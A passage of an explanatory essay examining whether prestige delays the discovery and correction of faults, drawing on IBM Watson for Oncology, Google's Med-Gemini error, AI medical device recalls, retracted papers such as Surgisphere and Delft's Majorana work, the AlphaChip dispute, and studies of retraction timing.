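Prestige probably did more to sell Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Watson was famous for beating two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, one of the best-known cancer hospitals in the United States, then trained the oncology system. Hospitals paid for it as a separate product, so convenience explains its adoption less well than it explains Epic's. They were in large part buying the judgement of Memorial Sloan Kettering's specialists, so using the system partly meant deferring to them.

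The evidence available to buyers came mainly from studies of how often Watson's advice matched that of doctors. In one study at Manipal Hospitals in India, it matched the advice of the hospital's panel of cancer specialists in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. Several of the authors worked for IBM, and a treatment counted as a match even if Watson had only listed it "for consideration". By this measure, a case also counts as a success if Watson and the specialists choose the same poor treatment, and as a failure if Watson chooses a better one. No randomized trial had shown that patients did better when their doctors used Watson.

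STAT reported in September 2017 that IBM had sold the system around the world without exposing it to critical review by outside scientists. In July 2018, STAT published details of internal IBM documents from summer 2017 that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, the system's training had relied on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. In one example, the system suggested treating a lung cancer patient who had severe bleeding with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the suggestion came from testing and didn't involve a real patient.

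The public learned of these faults from journalists and leaked documents about a year after people inside IBM had written them down. An external validation could have found them earlier by running the system on real cases and asking specialists to mark dangerous recommendations without knowing where each came from. IBM's control of the product would have made this difficult for anyone but a customer. The faults may have stayed hidden because hospitals trusted the two names or because few outsiders could test the system, and the published record isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

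### Med-Gemini's "basilar ganglia"

Google's paper of 6 May 2024 on Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models, has more than 50 authors and contains an error that anyone with a basic knowledge of brain anatomy could have found. In an example meant to show the system finding something that radiologists had missed, Med-Gemini reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an area of tissue damaged by a past loss of blood supply. The brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem.

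According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Bryan Moore, a neurologist, saw the authors promoting the paper, read it and told Google about the error. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without saying so. When Moore objected publicly, Google restored the original wording and added a caption describing "basilar" as a common mis-transcription that the model had learned from its training data. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article on 4 August 2025, a date recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*.

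Google called the error a misspelling that left the report's meaning unchanged, and said the system had correctly spotted a missed abnormality. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the Providence hospital group, disagreed: "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Doctors treat problems in the two structures very differently, and he worried that other AI systems would copy such errors from medical notes. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was more likely a hallucination, something the model had made up, than a typo.

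Google's explanation is plausible, because the two words are easy to confuse and the finding itself was apparently right. But it also means the model had learned to repeat a human mistake, which correcting the blog post doesn't fix. One wrong word in one report is weak evidence about Med-Gemini's accuracy. It is stronger evidence of how poorly the paper was checked, since all the authors and the medical professionals who reviewed it before publication missed an error in a showcase example.

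With so many authors, each may have assumed that someone else had read the scan reports closely. Jonathan Chen, a professor at Stanford, points to automation bias, the tendency to stop looking for errors in a system that is usually right. Neither explanation requires a famous developer. Google's fame may even have helped expose the error, since Moore came to the paper through its publicity. Moore also reported the error to Google well before The Verge's article appeared, so finding it took less than the 15 months between the paper and the article. After that, Moore mostly faced a delay in getting it corrected.

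Outsiders could themselves question MedGemma, a newer Google medical model, and they found faults in it faster. Within about two months of its release, Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, had shown it an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. The model found the problem when she included the patient's age and gender, but called the X-ray normal when she asked only what it showed.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

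Individual cases can't show whether faults in well-known developers' products usually take longer to surface. Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, offer a larger sample. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices by finding them substantially equivalent to existing products, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The manufacturer doesn't have to show in advance that patients benefit.

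Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. After adjusting for medical specialty, year and whether the manufacturer had reported any clinical validation, the researchers estimated that a publicly traded company's device had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, with a margin of error from 2.4 to 14.6.

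This may not contradict the idea that a big name protects a product, because a listed company isn't necessarily a prestigious one, and the study included small listed firms. Larger companies may also sell more copies of each device, so more people can notice a fault, or their devices may have more faults. Among recalled devices, 78 percent of those from established listed companies and 97 percent of those from smaller listed companies had no reported clinical validation, compared with 40 percent from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure leads listed companies to launch too early.

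The study found that 43 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, but it didn't compare how quickly different types of company recalled faulty devices. It also didn't count software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls, so a company that replaces a poor model with a better one, as Epic did, could correct a serious fault without adding to the figures.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorization. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one. The link was less certain once the researchers adjusted for other differences. They estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the rate of recall by 39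 percent, but the range of plausible values included no increase.

Many recalls also have little to do with how well a model predicts. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 162 recalls and traced 42 percent to software design, with others due to faulty components or manufacturing. A crash or a broken part is obvious to users, but a model that misses two-thirds of septic patients looks normal on the screen. Its users will learn how many patients it misses only if someone goes back through the records.

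## Getting a criticism accepted: retracted and disputed research

Someone who finds a fault in published research still has to get the authors, a journal or a university to correct it. Critics may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, editors may be reluctant to act, or the fault may be hard to prove. The table gives the main dates in five cases, two of which are still disputed.

| Research | Publication | First known private doubt | First public criticism | Official action |
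|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere, *The Lancet* | 22 May 2020 | No record | 28 May 2020 | Retraction, 4 June 2020 |
| Surgisphere, *New England Journal of Medicine* | 1 May 2020 | No record | 2 June 2020 | Retraction, 4 June 2020 |
| Marc Tessier-Lavigne, three papers | 1999 and 2001 | 2001 | 2015 | Retractions, 2023 |
| Delft's Majorana paper | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Retraction, 8 March 2021 |
| Google's chip design paper | June 2021 | Before submission | Spring 2022 | Warning note, September 2023; addendum, September 2024 |
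| Management paper on sustainability | 2014 | September 2023 | By spring 2025 | Correction of one result |

### A fault that outsiders could prove

Surgisphere, a small Chicago company run by Sapan Desai, said hundreds of hospitals around the world shared patient records with it. In May 2020, two of the world's leading medical journals published papers based on these records. The *New England Journal* paper concerned heart drugs and covid-19, and the *Lancet* paper reported higher death rates among covid-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, two malaria drugs. The World Health Organization then paused recruitment to its hydroxychloroquine trial, according to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*.

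WORLD's *Troubling retractions* recounts that hundreds of researchers signed an open letter, posted on 28 May, questioning the *Lancet* study. A second letter went to the *New England Journal* on 2 June. According to MORU, a tropical medicine research unit in Bangkok, one of the discrepancies was that in countries such as the UK and Turkey, Surgisphere's hospitals had supposedly treated more patients than were in hospital nationwide at the time. Anyone with the national totals could check this without seeing patient records.

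Desai's co-authors were also unusually willing to give up the papers, because they hadn't had access to the raw data and couldn't defend it. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) reports that Desai's three co-authors on the *Lancet* paper arranged an independent review with his consent. Surgisphere then refused to cooperate, and the three asked for a retraction. Desai's refusal to let an auditor see the records was enough, without proof that he had invented them.

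Critics took six days to respond publicly to the *Lancet* paper but 32 days to respond to the *New England Journal* paper. Both journals are prestigious and both papers used the same company's data, so the journals' standing doesn't explain the faster response. Funck-Brentano, who co-wrote a commentary on the *Lancet* paper, told Retraction Watch that nobody had criticized the earlier paper until the *Lancet* one appeared. In *A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial* (2020), he attributes the difference to the drug, which he says was "like a religion for some people". The halted trial also gave researchers a practical reason to examine the *Lancet* paper immediately.

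### When the authors hold the evidence

The Delft case took longer because critics needed the authors' unpublished measurements. Theory predicts that, under the right conditions, an electron in a very thin wire attached to a superconductor can behave as two separate halves, one at each end. Microsoft hoped to build a quantum computer with these halves, called Majorana particles. According to Bits&Chips, the company helped fund work at Delft University of Technology by Leo Kouwenhoven, a winner of the highest scientific award in the Netherlands, who later moved to Microsoft's laboratory on the same campus.

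The expected sign of a Majorana particle is that the wire's conductance, or how easily current flows through it, is exactly 2e²/h at zero voltage. Here e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant, and the value corresponds to a resistance of about 12,900 ohms. The conductance should stay at this value, forming what physicists call a plateau, when experimenters slightly change the magnetic field or the voltage on either of two nearby electrodes, the tunnel gate and the super gate. Kouwenhoven's group reported plateaus at the predicted value in *Nature* in 2018.

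Delft later asked four outside physicists to examine the full data. The table summarizes their findings, reported in Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues' *Nature paper “Quantized Majorana conductance” Report from independent experts*. It expresses conductance as a multiple of 2e²/h.

| What the group varied | Published data | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | Stays near 1.0 | Usually rises to a single peak, between about 0.8 and 1.3, then falls |
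| Tunnel gate | Flat at 1.0 over 0.35 volts | True flat stretch about half as wide; a similar one at 1.25 |
| Super gate | Rises to 1.0, where the graph ends | Continues through 1.0 and reaches 1.7 |

Some of the apparent plateaus came from charge jumps, in which a stray charge near the wire moves and in effect resets the device. In five measurements from the same period, the conductance reached 1.0 as the magnetic field increased. In four of them it peaked and then fell smoothly. In the fifth, a charge jump brought it back up to 1.0, which made the peak look like a plateau, and the group published that one. The group also cut a section containing a charge jump out of the tunnel-gate data and closed the gap without telling readers. Another graph included only points within a few percent of 1.0, so the conductance looked much steadier than it was.

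The group's search method made this kind of mistake likely. It adjusted the gates until the conductance reached 1.0 and then took detailed measurements around that setting. Because the peaks ranged from 0.8 to 1.3, the group could generally find a setting that gave 1.0, and any plateau it found there would be at 1.0. The group later discovered a calibration error, and its best plateau was actually at 1.1, where the theory predicts nothing special.

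Brouwer and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had fabricated data or meant to deceive. They concluded that the authors had "fooled themselves", a phrase from Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science* speech. They thought a careful reader could have noticed several problems in the published graphs, including the charge jumps. But the strongest evidence, such as the similar flat stretch at 1.25, was only in the unpublished data.

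Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, the two physicists who exposed the problem, had previously worked in Kouwenhoven's group. They obtained raw data and found that it didn't match the published figures, according to *Retracted Majorana papers* by QuTech, the Delft institute that Kouwenhoven had led. Delta, the university's newspaper, dates their challenge to 2019. The authors sent *Nature* an expression of concern in 2020, and the university began an investigation that spring. The authors then reanalysed their data and rebuilt the experiment to recalibrate it. They apologized for "insufficient scientific rigour" when they retracted the paper, according to Physics World's *Retraction of Nature paper puts Majorana research on a new path*. They had therefore spent at least part of the year between the expression of concern and the retraction finding out what was wrong.

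### Editors who did not act

Difficulty of proof explains much less of the delay in the case of Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who became president of Stanford University in 2016. A committee of Stanford's trustees later found that people had raised problems with his research in 2001, the early 2010s, 2015–16 and 2021. *Science Corrects Itself, Right?*, a Scientific American opinion piece by Retraction Watch founders Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus, describes what happened each time.

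In 2001 a colleague told Tessier-Lavigne about problems in a paper. He replied in writing that he would contact the journal and try to correct it, but didn't. He approached the journals in 2015 and 2016, after critics posted comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. *Cell* decided no correction was necessary. *Science* agreed to publish his corrections but never did.

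Tessier-Lavigne was already eminent, but on this occasion he asked for corrections and the editors failed to make them, which differs from the usual picture of a powerful author resisting criticism while timid editors defer to him. His standing may still have mattered, because some of the papers contained signs of image manipulation, and editors who trusted him may have been more willing to treat these as honest mistakes than to ask whether the papers should be retracted. Nobody has published enough of the correspondence to show whether they were.

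Theo Baker, a first-year student, began reporting on the papers for Stanford's student newspaper in November 2022. The committee's report, released in July 2023, criticized Tessier-Lavigne for failing to correct the record but did not find that he had manipulated data himself. He resigned as president and agreed to retract two papers in *Science* and one in *Cell*. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said he would have retracted the journal's two papers anyway. The journal had known about problems with them for at least seven years.

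Oransky and Marcus give several reasons why editors hesitate to retract papers. Authors hire lawyers to fight retractions, and publishers worry that admitting errors will damage their reputation and income. Editors often wait for universities to investigate, which can take years, and some then ignore the universities' requests. These reasons could also apply to unknown authors' papers, although a well-known author can probably afford a better lawyer and has a university with more to lose.

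Some journal editors pursue criticisms harder than universities do. Frolov and Mourik also questioned a paper in *Science* by a group at the University of Copenhagen, which had posted its manuscript in 2018. They asked for all the data, received more of it in November 2020 and concluded that it contradicted the main claims. According to Scientific American, the university's physics institute found "no problems with the paper". The editors of *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper anyway, and in October 2021 one of them filed a complaint asking the university for an independent investigation. The university appointed an outside panel in June 2022. *Science* eventually corrected the paper rather than retracting it, so the editors' persistence doesn't show that the critics were right about everything.

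### A dispute over what counts as a fair test

Google's paper on chip design is harder to judge than the others, because Google and its critics disagree about whether anyone has properly tested the method. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as areas of memory, among huge numbers of smaller components. The position of the macros affects how much wire the chip needs, how fast it runs and how much power it uses. In June 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that their AI system, later named AlphaChip, could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human designers on all the main measures.

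AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, and other software then positions the small components. Measuring the finished chip would take too long to do after every attempt, so the reward depends on a "proxy cost" that combines estimated wire length, density and congestion. A lower cost earns a higher reward. The usual estimate of wire length for a set of connected points is

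(max x − min x) + (max y − min y),

or half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), this gives 3 + 4 = 7.

Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, criticized the paper in *The False Dawn* (2023) and in a journal version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). One objection is that the paper reported better timing (whether signals arrive when they should), although the proxy cost doesn't measure timing. Timing results vary widely between runs, and the paper gave results for only five sections of chips without testing whether the improvements could be due to chance. Google's authors reply that the proxy cost correlates weakly but positively with most measures of the finished chip, and that other successful AI systems also train on imperfect stand-ins for what their developers want. A weak correlation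 makes some improvement plausible, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the results on five sections were due to chance.

Markov also objected that the six hours left out pre-training, in which AlphaChip is trained on other designs before it is given the new one. The team had pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 chip sections. Spread over the five test sections, that adds 9.6 hours to each, but the added time would be only about half an hour each if Google used the same pre-trained system on 100 sections. The objection therefore matters less for a company that designs chips often.

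According to Markov, who cites press reports, several Google researchers disputed the claims well before the team submitted the paper to *Nature*. In 2022 another group at Google argued in a manuscript called "Stronger Baselines" that simulated annealing, a decades-old method, did better than AlphaChip when properly set up. Simulated annealing repeatedly changes a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish the manuscript. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) say that an independent committee within Google found that the experiments didn't support the manuscript's conclusions.

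The main outside test came from the University of California, San Diego, in February 2023. Google had released code in January 2022, but not its data or all the code behind the paper, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had to reconstruct two missing parts for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In their tests, simulated annealing and commercial software both outperformed Google's method. Google's authors objected that the method tested wasn't the one they had described in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with changes that answered most of the objections, and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, revised in late 2025.

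| Google's objection | First test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Used Google's own pre-trained system, released in August 2024 |
| Too few processes collecting practice data | 26, against 512 in *Nature* | 256 |
| Too few graphics processors | 8, against 16 in *Nature* | 8, with the same amount of data per training step as in *Nature* |
| Training stopped too soon | Google says four of six cases hadn't settled | Twice the suggested length, with up to three attempts for larger designs |
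| Old chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | Added 7-nanometre designs |

Google's objection about pre-training was reasonable for the first test. In the *Nature* paper, a system without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. But Google had stated in its code documentation in January 2022 that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's. Cheng and colleagues also cite later work by Google researchers to argue that using fewer data collectors slows training without worsening the final layout.

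The updated test still favoured the older methods overall. On three test designs, commercial software needed 8, 13 and 30 percent less wire than AlphaChip's best layouts. AlphaChip also used much more computing power. However, it did slightly better than simulated annealing on one design and about as well as human designers on another.

These results don't show how AlphaChip performs on Google's own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in successive generations of its AI chips. They argue that the company wouldn't risk a multibillion-dollar project to protect a research paper. This is good evidence that the layouts were usable, but not that other software would have produced worse ones.

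They also describe a more relevant internal test from May 2020. Engineers compared layouts for 20 chip sections without knowing which method had produced each one. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Ignoring ties, coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about 5 percent of the time, but one as uneven as 15 to 1 far less often, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the second result. However, outsiders can't check how Google set up the commercial programs, and Google says the programs' licences prohibit public comparisons.

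Both sets of results could be right. A system pre-trained on Google's chips might do well on similar chips and poorly on others. Testing this would require Google to release some of its designs, or altered versions of them, along with the designs it used for pre-training. According to Cheng and colleagues, the full data and code were still unavailable in November 2025. Google's authors also say they asked the San Diego team more than ten times for files they needed to reproduce the team's first results and never got them.

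*Nature* added a note on 20 September 2023 warning readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims. The next day, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), the journal withdrew a favorable commentary by Andrew Kahng, a leader of the San Diego team who had also reviewed the paper. Kahng had asked for the withdrawal because new information about the methods had changed his assessment. He had a possible conflict of interest, since he helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to have beaten. But he had initially praised the paper, so rivalry alone doesn't explain his criticism.

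The journal then sent the paper through a second peer review. In April 2024, according to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told the authors there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* published an addendum by the authors in September 2024 and removed its warning. Markov says the addendum mostly repeated earlier arguments and addressed none of the main concerns. *Communications of the ACM* reported in November 2024 that outside experts still couldn't verify Google's claims.

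*Nature* had not retracted the paper by 2026, and the disagreement continued. Markov's journal article carried a notice that its publisher was investigating whether he had disclosed enough. Goldie and colleagues say he didn't tell readers that he co-wrote "Stronger Baselines", one of the two studies he relied on, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. These are serious reasons to read Markov's article with care, but they don't affect the San Diego results, which anyone with the right software licences can try to reproduce.

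Google's name may have helped the paper get published. One of *Nature*'s reviewers asked for tests on the field's public benchmarks, calling this standard practice, but the published paper included only one public design. An unknown company might have had more trouble publishing results that depended mostly on secret chips. The reviewers could also have found the method interesting enough to make an exception for anyone.

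### What a critic risks

In 2022, Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a manager who had challenged the chip paper. The company said that colleagues had accused him of harassing behaviour, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022). Chatterjee sued, alleging that Google had retaliated against him for refusing to take part in something unlawful. In July 2023, a judge tentatively ruled that the retaliation claims could proceed, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). Google had already got some of his other claims dismissed, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

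The ruling meant that Chatterjee had described a valid legal claim, which he would still have to prove. The parties settled in May 2024, so no court decided why Google had fired him or whether anyone had committed fraud. The paper's authors deny any fraud. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee had said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The case therefore can't establish that Google punishes critics, but it could still have frightened other employees, whatever the reason for the firing.

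In January 2026 Andrew King, a management researcher at Boston University, published an account of his attempt to correct a 2014 paper in *Management Science* by Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim. The paper reported that companies with strong sustainability policies did better on the stock market than similar companies without them, and it had more than 6,000 citations. King emailed the authors in September 2023 to say he couldn't reproduce their method and to ask for help. He says he sent about six more messages and got no reply.

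King then asked colleagues to encourage the authors to respond. One said that getting involved "would cause conflict", and another was too busy. A third, whom King describes as an internationally respected scholar with a chaired position at a leading university, told him, "I'm too much of a coward." Worry about losing a job can't fully explain why someone that secure was afraid. Researchers depend on one another for reviews, invitations and recommendations, and a senior professor can lose goodwill that would also have helped students and junior colleagues.

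The rule for deciding whether to check a system, s · d · B > c, needs changing for someone who has already found a fault. Let a be the chance that a journal accepts the criticism, and let r be the expected loss from retaliation. Going public is then worthwhile if

a · B > c + r.

Suppose the reward B is worth 100 to the critic, and writing up the criticism takes effort worth 20. Without any risk of retaliation, the critic should go ahead if the chance of acceptance is above 20 percent. A 10 percent chance of losing something worth 500 adds an expected loss of 50, so the chance of acceptance must now exceed 70 percent. A critic who puts that chance at 50 percent will keep quiet, but would go ahead if the risk were removed or if the editor accepted 80 percent of sound criticisms. Fear and editors' reluctance thus reinforce each other, and we can't tell from a critic's silence which mattered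 more.

King submitted a comment to *Management Science*, which rejected it. He says the reviewers objected to his tone instead of addressing his evidence, and that one was inclined not to read a revision unless the original authors supplied a note. That would have let the authors block a revision by not answering. The journal also rejected two appeals.

The authors did admit one error to the editor. They had called a key result statistically significant when it wasn't, and explained that they had accidentally left out the word "not". King asked the journal to correct this and says it refused. He then posted about the error on LinkedIn, and within days heard that a correction was coming. The journal told him that the authors had submitted one before his post but someone had misplaced it. If so, poor administration caused the delay rather than deference, although it's hard to know how long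 the correction would have stayed lost without the post.

His other criticism was harder to prove. The study paired companies that had strong sustainability policies with very similar companies that didn't. If the pairs aren't close, some other difference between the companies could explain their returns. The study reported close matches for 98 percent of the companies, but King could match fewer than 15 percent under the same rules. He simulated the matching and concluded that a match rate as high as the one reported was extraordinarily unlikely.

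After King complained to Harvard Business School and London Business School in 2025, the authors acknowledged that they had misdescribed the method. They said the description came from an exploratory study they had cut to save space, and that they had left those sentences in by mistake. King disputes this, saying that the claim appears in the earliest draft he could find and that no available draft contains the exploratory study.

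London Business School found no intentional falsehood by its professor, Ioannou. It said Ioannou hadn't had access to the raw data or done the analyses. The school called the problem minor but also found "poor practice", which it planned to address through training or similar measures. Harvard told King that it wouldn't inform him of any outcome. Another journal published King's replication in spring 2025, but *Management Science* had not corrected the description of the method when he wrote his account.

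Most of these details come from King, and the authors or the journal might describe the exchanges differently. But the authors themselves admitted both errors, so the evidence for those doesn't depend on whether King was fair. The paper's fame may have made the errors harder to admit, and it may also be why King persisted for more than two years.

### Critics whom fame attracted

Prestige brought scrutiny in most of these cases, even where it may also have slowed correction. Stanford's student newspaper had an obvious interest in the university's president, and it would probably have ignored the same images in old papers by a little-known professor. Tessier-Lavigne had already been an eminent scientist for years, but now he held a job that reporters at Stanford cared about, so scientific prestige and public visibility had different effects.

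Google's chip paper drew criticism from at least two separate groups of experts, even though nobody could fully rerun the work. If it had appeared in an obscure journal, few people would have spent years reconstructing its missing code. King, too, chose a paper that executives and senior officials had cited. These cases can't show that famous work takes longer to correct, because similar errors in obscure papers may never come to light.

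A public failure can also make people check a developer's later work more closely. A second Delft paper was retracted from *Nature* in 2022, after its authors found that they had removed and cropped data without justification. In *Authors retract second Majorana paper from Nature* (2022), Mourik told Retraction Watch that the paper was part of a pattern of unreliable papers from the group. When Microsoft researchers published another paper on the subject in *Nature* in February 2025, physicists already had reasons to be suspicious.

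Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, published a critique of that paper in *Nature* in June 2026, according to GDN Online. Microsoft stands by the research, and the journal isn't retracting it. The company also said that the two retracted papers came from outside its own laboratories and that it hadn't reviewed their data before publication. Even after the earlier retractions, the critique took 16 months to appear.

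## Measured delays: retractions and recalls

Retraction databases cover thousands of papers, so researchers can look for patterns beyond a few well-known cases. They usually measure the time from publication to retraction, which combines discovery delay and correction delay. Journals retracted Tessier-Lavigne's papers 22 to 24 years after publication, but only the last eight of those years came after public criticism.

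Two of the main findings appear to conflict. *Falsified papers in high-impact journals were slow to retract* (Trikalinos et al., 2008) found that papers took more than three times as long to retract when the alleged fraud involved a senior researcher rather than a junior one. *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) found that an author's prominence had no systematic effect on retraction.

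### Senior culprits and prominent authors

Trikalinos and colleagues studied 63 papers that 14 leading journals retracted between 1980 and early 2006 over alleged falsification. The median time to retraction was 28 months overall, 79 months when a senior researcher was implicated and 22 months when a junior one was. Only 25 people were implicated in the 63 papers, so one senior researcher with many old papers could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore also measured the time from each person's first fraudulent paper to their first retraction. The median was 34 months, and the time again differed clearly between senior and junior researchers.

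Colleagues may have trusted senior researchers more, but the delay has other possible explanations. The head of a laboratory can usually inspect a junior colleague's raw data and report a problem, but nobody in the laboratory has the same power over the head. A postdoctoral researcher on a three-year contract also has less time to publish fraudulent work before moving on. Seniority may also be partly a result of the delay, because someone who starts inventing data early in their career and escapes notice for seven years may be senior by the time anyone finds out.

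Furman and colleagues studied biomedical retractions of every kind from 1972 to 2006. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), they found 677 and compared each retracted paper with those published just before and after it. Half the retractions came within 24 months. Retracted papers were more likely than the others to have been highly cited in their first year and to have come from top US universities. But the time to retraction was unrelated to the characteristics of the article, author or institution, according to a passage reproduced in *Governance in the scientific community* (2012).

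Both findings can be right, because the studies measured different things. Furman and colleagues included honest mistakes, which authors have less reason to hide or deny, so seniority could matter in fraud cases without much affecting the average. A paper with a prominent author may also have a junior culprit. If a student invents data in a famous professor's laboratory, the professor may report the student quickly, which would shorten the average delay for prominent authors. Trikalinos and colleagues studied only elite journals, where even junior authors' papers have many readers.

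A study would need to compare frauds by famous and little-known laboratory heads to separate the effects of prestige and authority. Trikalinos and colleagues had only 25 implicated authors in their study, too few to do this reliably.

### Causes, publishers and journal rank

In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) studied 25,480 retracted research articles from all fields. The mean time to retraction was 1,045 days and the median was 640. Some extremely slow retractions raise the mean, including one that came 81 years after publication.

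They estimated the effect of each characteristic with the model

log(t) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + σε,

where t is the time to retraction, the Xs are characteristics of the paper and ε is the error. A characteristic with coefficient β multiplies the expected time by e^β. Problems with data multiplied it by 1.51 and an investigation by the journal or publisher by 1.16. Faulty references multiplied it by 0.83, probably because a reader can see them without rerunning anything.

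The model doesn't include a journal's impact factor, a common proxy for prestige that measures how often other papers cite its articles. Joëts and Mignon left it out because earlier research had found that it was only modestly related to the time to retraction. They found that predatory publishers, which skip proper peer review, retracted papers about 24 percent faster than others. They think this is because the faults in predatory journals are easier to see, so the difference may not mean that reputable journals are slower to admit mistakes.

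The publisher can matter much more than any of these characteristics. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) compared 46,087 retractions since 1997.

| Publisher | Median days to retraction | Retractions per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 41 | 17.7 |
| ACM | 189 | 5.7 |
| Hindawi | 480 | 320.0 |
| Elsevier | 558 | 4.0 |
| Springer Nature | 643 | 9.1 |
| IOS Press | 651 | 283.8 |
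| Taylor & Francis | 758 | 6.5 |
| SAGE | 818 | 5.5 |
| Wiley | 940 | 6.2 |
| PLoS | 1,568 | 26.8 |

Much of the variation comes from what publishers retract and how they do it. Nearly all the retractions at IEEE and ACM, two societies for engineers and computer scientists, were of conference papers. ACM made 347 of its 354 retractions in a single quarter of 2021, when it withdrew the proceedings of two conferences. A publisher that withdraws a whole conference's papers within months will have a short median delay, however eminent the authors are. PLoS is the slowest of the ten, but its retraction rate is almost seven times Elsevier's. Its most common reasons include duplicated images and doubts about data, which can take years to come to light, so its long median may partly reflect a willingness to re-examine old papers.

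The median time to retraction is 38 times as long at PLoS as at IEEE, but was less than four times as long for senior culprits as for junior ones. Anyone comparing famous and obscure authors could therefore easily mistake a difference between publishers for an effect of prestige.

Studies disagree on whether higher-ranked journals retract papers sooner. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, cite a 2017 study by Rai and Sabharwal that found no correlation between impact factor and delay, and a 2021 study by Madhugiri and colleagues that found shorter delays at journals with higher impact factors. Khurana, Uddin and Sharma (2024), in *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research*, also found faster retraction at higher-ranked journals. Among 400 retracted papers on covid-19, the average delay was 7.7 months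 in the top quarter of journals, 10.4 in the second and 12.6 in the bottom. But the bottom quarter had only seven papers, and covid-19 research in leading journals got exceptional attention.

The evidence on universities is no clearer. Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Retraction*, found that papers from elite universities were less likely to be retracted than others, but that those retracted were retracted sooner. Furman and colleagues found no link between a paper's institution and how quickly it was retracted, and the retracted papers they studied came disproportionately from top US universities.

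### Attention without prestige

The link between citations and retraction has held up in a larger sample. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journal and year. The retracted papers had about 1.3 times as many citations in each of the five years before the year of retraction. Trikalinos and colleagues found no such difference in the first 12 months after publication, but they studied far fewer papers, all from widely read journals.

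Citations are an imperfect measure of attention because famous authors get more of them. Zheng and colleagues came closer to separating attention from prestige. They took retracted papers published between 2012 and 2021 and selected those with the most mentions in the news, in blogs or on the social network X before retraction. They matched each one with three retracted papers that had no mentions but were in the same broad field and similar in publication year, journal citation rate and how often others had cited the best-known author. Papers with many mentions in the news or on X were retracted sooner. Papers with many blog mentions also tended to be retracted sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

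Attention may have prompted journals to act, but the two groups of papers also had different faults. Mistakes were the reason for 61 percent of retractions among papers with heavy news coverage, compared with 32 percent among those without coverage. Across the whole sample, retractions for mistakes took 783 days on average, and those for falsification and manipulation took 1,142. The matching didn't account for the cause of retraction, so some of the difference in speed could come from easier cases getting more coverage. The coverage may also have resulted from the criticism. A program that scores the emotional tone of words classed the mentions of 89 percent of the heavily covered papers as negative, and some of those reports may have appeared only after a critic had found the fault.

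### The faults nobody finds

All these averages leave out faults that nobody has caught, which can make the group with better scrutiny look slower.

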